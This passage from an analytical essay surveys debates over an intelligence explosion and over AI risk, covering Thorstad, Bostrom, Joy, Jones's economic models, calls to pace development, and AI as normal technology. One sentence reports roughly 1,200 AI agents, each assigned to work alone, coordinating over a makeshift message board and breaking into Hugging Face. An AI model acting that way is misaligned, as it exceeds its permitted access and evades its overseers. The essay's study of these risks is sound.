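Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which their intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude.

His first reason is that growth of this kind is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many fast-growing quantities have also slowed down before reaching their predicted explosion. A well-known 1960 model of world population, based on its accelerating growth, gave an infinite number of people by 2026. Fisher and Severini describe a similar case, in which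 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected the curve of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

How unusual the claim is depends on the comparison. A reader commenting on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, cited research suggesting that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, further acceleration would continue an old pattern. The reader conceded that a pattern in the economy does not by itself imply one in intelligence.

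The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain. He accepts that AI systems would cope better with the growing mass of existing knowledge, which is one reason ideas become harder to find.

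The same reader accepted that each improvement gets harder but denied that progress must therefore slow. If each doubling of intelligence takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but lets the AI systems do twice as much research in a month, then a first doubling that takes twelve months is followed by a second that takes nine and a third that takes less than seven. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, the second would take eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the condition for an explosion as returns to research effort above 1, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the evidence on whether software research meets it inconclusive. A later section covers that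 evidence and the technologist Ramez Naam's 2026 case against an explosion. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, so his second reason cannot settle the matter unless returns diminish fast enough.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating electricity all take time, and any of them could be the slow tenth.

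Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, develops this argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposing that experiments are the slow part of research. In his simulation, an artificial researcher tests one idea at a time. Greater intelligence makes it more likely to choose a productive idea but doesn't shorten the test. A researcher that picks the best idea nine times in ten, and guesses otherwise, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so one time in ten. In the simulations, it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. When tests took a hundred times as long, even a researcher that always picked the best idea needed about 900 units of time instead of about nine.

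The ceiling exists because the researcher in Luuk's model can do no better than always choose the best idea, and cannot invent a quicker test. These assumptions fit a clinical trial reasonably well. Luuk accepts that the limit is looser for purely digital work. Much of the research that would drive an intelligence explosion is digital, although training a large AI system is itself a slow and expensive experiment.

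Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Kurzweil foresaw most of this and expects a new kind of hardware to take over. Thorstad would reply that even a successful search for a replacement takes time, and that growth slows during the search.

The fifth reason, and the most original, is Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers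 had become 33 million times more intelligent. If the pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to outscore the opponent by about ten to one, and a player with an 800-point lead by about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites those who disagree with him to name a measure that shows exponential gains. These odds are one, although winning chess games is very different from designing a better AI system.

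### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

The choice of scale also matters for the two philosophical arguments that Thorstad examines. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was perhaps only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped to create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that large returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence, though they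 do not show that it is false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines the speed of improvement as "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once an AI system does its own design work, optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the speed of improvement is proportional to *I*², and intelligence grows hyperbolically. In Bostrom's example, it doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

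Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might produce a working copy of a human brain in software and then quickly simplify it. They could also give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue for long, and he points out that humanity already has the knowledge in its libraries. He thinks two further suggestions, that one clever insight might produce superintelligence and that a system might suddenly become good at improving itself, restate the hypothesis without supporting it.

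Bostrom's remaining argument is historical. He supposes that capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

This reply weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added unit, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort needed for each added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were measured in transistors, Bostrom's argument would still lead to hyperbolic growth.

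Thorstad's case against him therefore depends on the fifth reason. If each doubling of transistors adds only one equal step of intelligence, then each step has become eighteen times harder, and the explosion fails. Neither man has an agreed scale for intelligence, so the history of chips cannot show who is right. It would help more to measure how quickly AI systems shorten the time needed to build their successors, which does not require a definition of intelligence.

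### Small advantages and large results

The essayist Gwern Branwen draws nearly the opposite lesson from chess ratings in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The strongest program of 2016 was rated 476 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player in history, so it should have won about 94 per cent of single games against him. Because even a modest advantage in each game grows over a series, it should have won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

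Branwen was answering Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, not Thorstad. Both had argued from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. In an earlier essay, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, and self-improvement would die out.

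Branwen objects that the system could do better than 70 per cent just by copying itself. He also argues that steep difficulty matters less in practice than in theory, because people seldom need a perfect answer. For example, finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is intractable, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Faster hardware and better programming can also raise the limit considerably, and a system that earns large returns can buy more of both.

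His comparison with animals is more persuasive. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but it is not obviously eleven times better at anything. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Although each extra neuron seems to have brought a smaller gain than the last, the total gain was still enough for humans to go to the Moon and drive many other species to extinction.

Branwen's argument is a good reply to the view that rising difficulty will make advanced AI unimportant, but a weaker reply to Thorstad, who is asking whether improvement will accelerate. Many of Branwen's examples are contests, in which the competitor with a small lead takes the whole prize. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can become a billionaire. Companies also compete to design the next AI system, but being slightly ahead of a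 rival doesn't make the system easier to design.

Branwen and Thorstad also define a singularity differently. Branwen requires only that intelligence end up well above the human level, wherever it stops, while Thorstad requires sustained growth. When a reader of *Summary* asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough, a reply that appears to be Thorstad's compared a short burst to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, even if growth then slowed. A machine somewhat more capable than any person, running in millions of copies, would count as a singularity for Branwen and that reader, but it would not refute Thorstad's argument.

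## The view that the dangers are a reason to hold back

A machine somewhat more capable than any person would alarm the critics who want to hold back, even if it did not go on to improve itself ever faster.

### Joy's premises

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had spent his career speeding up technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. He had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. Then physicists convinced him that circuits built from single molecules would keep it going for thirty more years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030. If that forecast is wrong, much of the danger he describes is further away.

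Joy's first premise is that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so one engineered virus or microscopic machine can become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had worked for twenty-five years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables the network, but he thought that in the physical world it could destroy living things. His extreme case, taken from the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, is "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that outcompete natural life and reduce it to dust. Viruses do copy themselves, but in 2000 nobody had built a robot or a nanomachine that could do so outside controlled conditions.

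Joy's next premise is that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies, whereas an atomic bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium, which for decades only governments could obtain. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". This overstates the case, since even a complete recipe for a virus is useless to someone without laboratory skills. But his argument requires only that such weapons be much easier to make than nuclear ones.

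Joy argues that small groups could do enormous harm, because knowledge would give them access to technologies that can multiply the damage by copying themselves. His example is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs over seventeen years. Joy remarks that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy saw no profit for them in publicising the dangers.

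Joy rejects the alternatives and concludes that people should give up some lines of research altogether. He objects that escaping into space would leave most people behind, and that the protective nanomachines Drexler had proposed might attack the natural world as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. But the failure of other remedies does not show that relinquishment would work.

Joy's evidence that holding back can work is the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. The weapons were hard to invent but would be easy to copy, so developing them would have armed America's enemies. An international ban followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Russia's president admitted twenty years later. The precedent shows that a country can decide to stop, but not that it can tell whether its rivals have stopped too.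 Joy expected verification to be harder still for technologies with large commercial markets. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's worry about self-copying technologies but would accept only narrow bans.

### The reply that Joy leaves out society

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought that Joy saw the technology clearly but almost entirely overlooked the society around it. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they call this tunnel vision and find it in both optimists and pessimists. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. In 1974 experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100 because of cost, protest, regulation and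 technical problems. Brown and Duguid argue that technology and society shape each other, so a forecast that extrapolates only from the technology's progress will usually be wrong.

Their best example was genetically modified crops, which in the late 1990s looked unstoppable to supporters and opponents alike. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in many countries had turned against them. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink. It then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops, an outcome nobody could have predicted by studying the plant.

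Brown and Duguid also argue that copying depends on its surroundings. They cite the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that population would grow 256-fold in two centuries while food production grew only ninefold. World population instead grew about sixfold, and farming kept up. Viruses stop spreading if they kill their hosts too quickly, and people can also fight them with sanitation, reporting and quarantine. Artificial replicators would be even more fragile, because they would depend on special conditions that people control.

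This is a good answer to Joy's claim that technology has "no brakes", but the brakes it describes work best on products that companies sell openly. A boycott that could ruin a seed company would not stop a terrorist, who has no customers. Brown and Duguid are also a little unfair to treat the refusal of individual scientists as Joy's main remedy, since he also calls for treaties and inspections. Like Joy, Brown and Duguid want new institutions, and they accept that warnings like his help to create them. If those institutions then prevent the disaster, the warning will look mistaken, so past false alarms are hard to interpret.

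Later events have undermined their reassurance about AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They expected artificial life to remain more of a metaphor than a threat until its members could hold a debate or reach an agreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, each assigned to work alone, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

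### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes Joy's fear more general and more exact by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it would have no way to undo the invention if it did.

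Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and the police could not have confiscated all the glass to prevent people from making bombs.

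The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

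If that residual is one person in a million, it contains about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom estimates that persuading half of them to change their minds would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future weapon. If the number could lie anywhere across five powers of ten, halving the residual covers only three-tenths of one power, or 6 per cent of the range.

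Easy weapons are only one kind of black ball, and Bostrom lists four.

| Type | How the disaster comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
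| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times as severe as expected |
| 0 | People who cooperate well still overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The last type has a mild historical parallel. Scientists calculated that an American nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

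Bostrom agrees with Joy that some research is too dangerous to pursue, and he gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium. But he thinks that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, as Buterin later proposed. This approach may only delay the danger, so a general defence against weapons that are easy to make would need policing good enough to stop almost every attempt.

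Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 a person, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. Governments might have to build it in advance, because someone could misuse a laboratory's findings within days of publication. Bostrom does not say that governments should, on balance, build such a system. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

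Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and that a world government with a bad ideology might never lose power. He also suspects that stronger control within states could worsen conflict between them. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that worldwide state surveillance would not help even if some technologies would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents them. Governments built the nuclear arsenals, it argues, and a surveillance system is least likely to restrain the people who run it.

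The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the residual is not a fixed group, because oppressive governments create the people who want to destroy everything. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The novel is not evidence for his claim, but the objection is serious for a policy that has to stop nearly every attacker. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. Such a map would face Szilard's problem, since it would also show attackers where to look.

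The vulnerable world hypothesis could still be true despite these objections, but they suggest that, if it is, the measures needed to prevent a catastrophe may be almost as dangerous as the technologies they guard against. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a long run of harmless inventions is only weak evidence that no future invention will be catastrophic.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

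Bostrom leaves open how large a danger must be to outweigh the benefits of progress. The economist Charles Jones works this out for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he took up the subject because AI's own developers acknowledge both enormous benefits and a danger that could exceed that of nuclear weapons.

In the simplest version, which Jones also presented to the online seminar Markus Academy (2023), society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Suppose that each year raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. Society wants the highest value of the chance of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from consumption *c*. One more year is worthwhile as long as the gain from extra consumption exceeds the expected loss from extinction:

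*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) > *δ* × *u*(*c*)

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *u*′(*c*) is the utility of a little more consumption. Dividing both sides by *δ* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives a simpler rule: society should continue while *g*/*δ* is greater than *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)). The left side is 10 in this example. The right side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which Jones sets at about 6 for present-day Americans. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, or $250,000 for each of forty remaining years, about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

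The value of a year of life relative to consumption is now 6, which is below 10, so society should start the AI. This value rises as people grow richer, and society should stop the AI when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

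| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, today = 1 | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% | 7.7% |

With logarithmic utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become fifty-five times richer. With γ at 2, it stops accepting the risk after four and a half years, because wellbeing has a ceiling. If today's wellbeing is 6 on Jones's scale, unlimited wealth raises it only to 7, and risking 6 to gain 1 is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any danger.

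If γ is 2 or more, even infinite economic growth would not justify a large risk, which is why the difference matters for the debate over a singularity. Economists often use values in that range, but they estimate them from ordinary decisions about saving and insurance. Nobody has observed how people value consumption fifty-five times higher than today's. The yearly risk matters at least as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start the AI, whatever the value of γ.

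Jones finds an important exception for longer lives. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan and changed nothing else, a 50 per cent risk of extinction would exactly offset the gain for people who cared only about their own lives. This calculation puts numbers on the accelerationist argument about cancer patients, but it counts only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who gives those generations weight should accept much less risk.

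Results of this kind can also be sensitive to technical errors. "The AI Dilemma", a summary and extension of Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, included a table of the best length for a pause. In August 2025 its author reported an error that had made the program return a locally best answer rather than the best one overall. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases.

The choice between continuing and stopping also leaves out the option of spending money to make AI safer, which is the subject of a follow-up paper listed by Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. That would justify very large safety budgets if the spending reduced the risk.

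### Whether faster growth could lower the total risk

In Jones's simple model, the danger ends when society switches the AI off. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell question that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They consider the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, and point out that halting technological progress can be dangerous too. If the world stays for a thousand years at a stage of technology with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 63 per cent.

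Faster development then reduces the risk in one way, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. The total risk is 9.5 per cent if a stage lasts a century, but 4.9 per cent if it lasts fifty years.

Wealth also makes people more willing to give up consumption for safety, because they lose less wellbeing by doing so and have a better future to protect. Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore find that, with good policy and under fairly broad conditions, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, much as pollution has often done in industrialising countries. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. The argument about wealth depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly as people get richer, which also makes Jones's society cautious. That rapid decline supports stopping if stopping is safe, but it can support speeding up if the danger would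 continue anyway.

The argument works for dangers that last as long as a stage of development does, such as large nuclear arsenals, but less well for dangers that come with each new invention. In Bostrom's urn, where each ball is an invention, drawing twice as fast does not change the number of draws needed to reach a given technology, so the total risk stays the same. If haste leads people to skip tests, the total risk rises. The model behind the argument also assumes that society increases its safety spending as soon as that becomes worthwhile. Competing companies and governments may not do so, and some safety measures, such as treaties, take years however rich people are.

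### Pacing the frontier

By 2026 people building advanced AI were themselves arguing for restraint. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI (September 2026), in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", listed his three steps as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. "Pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter, means slowing the development of the most capable systems, a much milder step than Joy's relinquishment. Some companies had already paused parts of their work.

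Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, explain in more detail why an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Society would have less time to prepare for threats such as engineered viruses and cyberattacks. As AI systems took over research, people would lose the opportunity and the expertise to find mistakes, and a faulty system could corrupt its successors. A company or government with a modest lead could turn that lead into overwhelming power, which might tempt its rivals to attack first, as in Bostrom's type 2a.

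They present these dangers as possible rather than certain, and note that AI could also speed up safety research. They want companies to report how much of their research AI systems are doing, and governments to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion before it starts, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow by then. They do not ask for a general halt.

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much. In autumn 2026 he argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that if an intelligence explosion begins once AI reaches some threshold, halving the pace of progress only delays it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Halving the pace roughly doubles the time remaining, so the delay is shortest when the danger is closest. He argues that only a complete halt would prevent the explosion. Like Vinge, he thinks a halt is impossible, though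 he believes people could manage a slowdown if they were frightened enough. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts, and thinks that even steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Smith is right that a slowdown cannot permanently prevent something people will eventually build, but he is too dismissive of the years it would gain. On Jones's figures, two more years of life are worth about twelve years of consumption to each person, even if nobody uses the time to reduce the danger. That benefit has to be weighed against the deaths that AI would have prevented had it arrived sooner, as Andreessen would point out.

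His calculation also assumes that people halve the pace of progress before the explosion and then do nothing to slow the explosion itself. Suppose an explosion would compress five years of progress into six months. Halving its speed would add only six months, but holding progress to the earlier rate would spread it over the full five years. To hold it to that rate, governments would need to recognise the start of an explosion while it was still happening inside private companies, and every serious competitor would have to slow down.

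## The view that harm itself slows progress

Governments and companies would have to agree to act in time to hold an intelligence explosion to an earlier pace. A fourth group of writers expects a slowdown even without such an agreement, because faster change does more harm, and that harm slows further change.

Harm can slow research in three ways. A disaster can destroy capacity, as a war would if it wrecked the few factories that make the most advanced chips. People can boycott a technology that has hurt or frightened them, or pass laws against it. A ban, unlike wartime destruction, requires voters or officials to blame the technology for the harm. Upheaval can also cut research funding, because customers lose their incomes or investors stop expecting a return.

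Most of the writers whose work supports this view were discussing subjects other than a singularity.

### Revenge effects and normal accidents

In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner collected cases in which a technology defeats its own purpose, which he called revenge effects and distinguished from side effects. Hair loss from chemotherapy is a side effect, while a second cancer caused by the treatment is a revenge effect. Similarly, heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so researchers have to find new drugs just to keep curing the same infections.

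Tenner thought that modern technology tends to replace sudden disasters with chronic problems that need constant attention. This attention is a burden, much like that of complexity in Tainter's account of Rome, and it could slow progress by keeping researchers busy with repairs. The effect need not be large, though. If repairs rose from a fifth of all research to three-fifths, the effort left for new work would halve, and doubling total effort would make up the loss. Tenner also observed that disasters provoke improvements, as when the sinking of the *Titanic* led to ice patrols and stricter rules on lifeboats.

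In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will eventually have accidents, however careful people are. The first property is complexity, by which he meant that a system's parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, several small faults can combine to cause an accident. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

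His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, because it registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Extra safety devices are only a partial remedy, since they add parts that can interact. Going from ten parts to a hundred raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950.

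Perrow's theory predicts accidents, but not that they will stop a technology. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power but was willing to keep air travel and chemical plants and make them safer, because people would find those much harder to do without. One comment in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* applies a similar idea to the singularity, proposing a "resistive term". It argues that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any group of minds that began to pull away from the rest of humanity. That is plausible, but interruptions are usually short, and the group could carry on once the power came back.

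### Collingridge's dilemma

Restricting a technology at the right time is often difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission of the early twentieth century that considered the motor car and thought its worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities. Later governments could see the effects, but by then voters relied on cars to get to work.

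This dilemma partly supports the view that harm slows progress, because it suggests that planned control will usually fail to prevent the harm. But it also suggests that the harm will come when the technology is hardest to restrict, which weakens the view. Rapid progress makes both problems worse. If people come to depend on a technology within three years, and lawmakers need five years to respond to evidence of harm, every law will come after the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can easily correct or abandon if they turn out badly. That takes planning, so it is of little help to anyone who expects a slowdown without it.

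### Ford on lost demand

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that automation would undermine progress toward a singularity by reducing consumer demand. Automating most routine jobs requires far less advanced technology than a singularity does, he reasoned, so mass unemployment would come first. Because workers are also the customers for nearly everything that companies sell, sales would fall as wages disappeared, and companies would lose their reason to invest in the research that a singularity requires.

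The last step of Ford's argument is weak. Wages that companies no longer pay become profits or lower prices. Suppose that an economy with an income of 100 moves 12 from workers, who spend 95 per cent of what they receive, to owners, who spend half. Consumption falls by 5.4, but the owners may well invest the 6 they did not spend in more automation. Ford would answer that nobody builds factories for customers who have no money. That is true of factories that make consumer goods, but less true of research that a government pays for or that one company sells to another. The argument also depends on governments not replacing the lost wages. Ford recommended that they replace them, which would preserve most of the demand.

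### Vinge on how a singularity might fail

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a different loss of demand, in which customers can afford better computers but have no use for them. In this scenario, programmers never learn to exploit more powerful hardware, and large projects fail so badly that their backers have to abandon them. Attempts at total automation fail worst of all. Vinge remarked that human air traffic controllers occasionally direct two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could direct a dozen to the same point at once.

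After enough failures of this kind, customers stop asking for faster chips, and manufacturers slow their plans to improve them. Moore's law then fails even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. Research into new materials also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Data storage is among the last technologies to stop improving because its structure is simple and regular. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly computer enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around asking where the singularity was.

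The argument is useful because each step is ordinary. Accidents reduce demand and weak demand reduces investment, so progress can slow without a ban. However, the argument depends on software remaining unable to use the hardware, which is no longer the case with large language models. Their developers found that more computing power reliably improved the results, and they have bought as much as they could.

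Vinge also considered how disasters could destroy the capacity for progress. One of his scenarios is a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, made worse by environmental stress. In another, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers because disasters eventually happen even with the best planning. He found this more plausible than a peaceful golden age, but admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such falls would be. History so far gives little support for a lasting setback. The Black Death makes "barely a nick" on his diagram of technology against population.

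Rapid growth also makes up losses quickly. If computing capacity doubles every two years and a war destroys nine-tenths of it, capacity returns to its old level in less than seven years, provided that growth resumes at once. That is an optimistic assumption, since the engineers, suppliers and electricity supply would all have to survive the war. But to postpone a singularity for long, a disaster would have to stop capacity from growing again, not just destroy what exists. Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic future.

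### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring slow change. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by individual users, and their wider spread through society. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much.

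Safety is one reason organisations are slow to adopt new techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Organisations have reason to be cautious with newer ones. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor had spotted the infection first.

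The need for safety also slows learning. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not gather data by putting cars that drove badly on public roads.

Other delays have nothing to do with harm. People take time to change their habits, and companies take longer to reorganise. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These delays may well slow the effects of AI more than safety does, but only the safety part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case supports the view that harm slows progress.

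Critics question how much of the change will be slow. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In Noahpinion, Smith cites studies of electrification and computerised machinery to argue that a technology spreads fast within an industry once it is useful enough there to pay for itself. An economy can adopt a technology slowly overall while individual industries change abruptly at different times.

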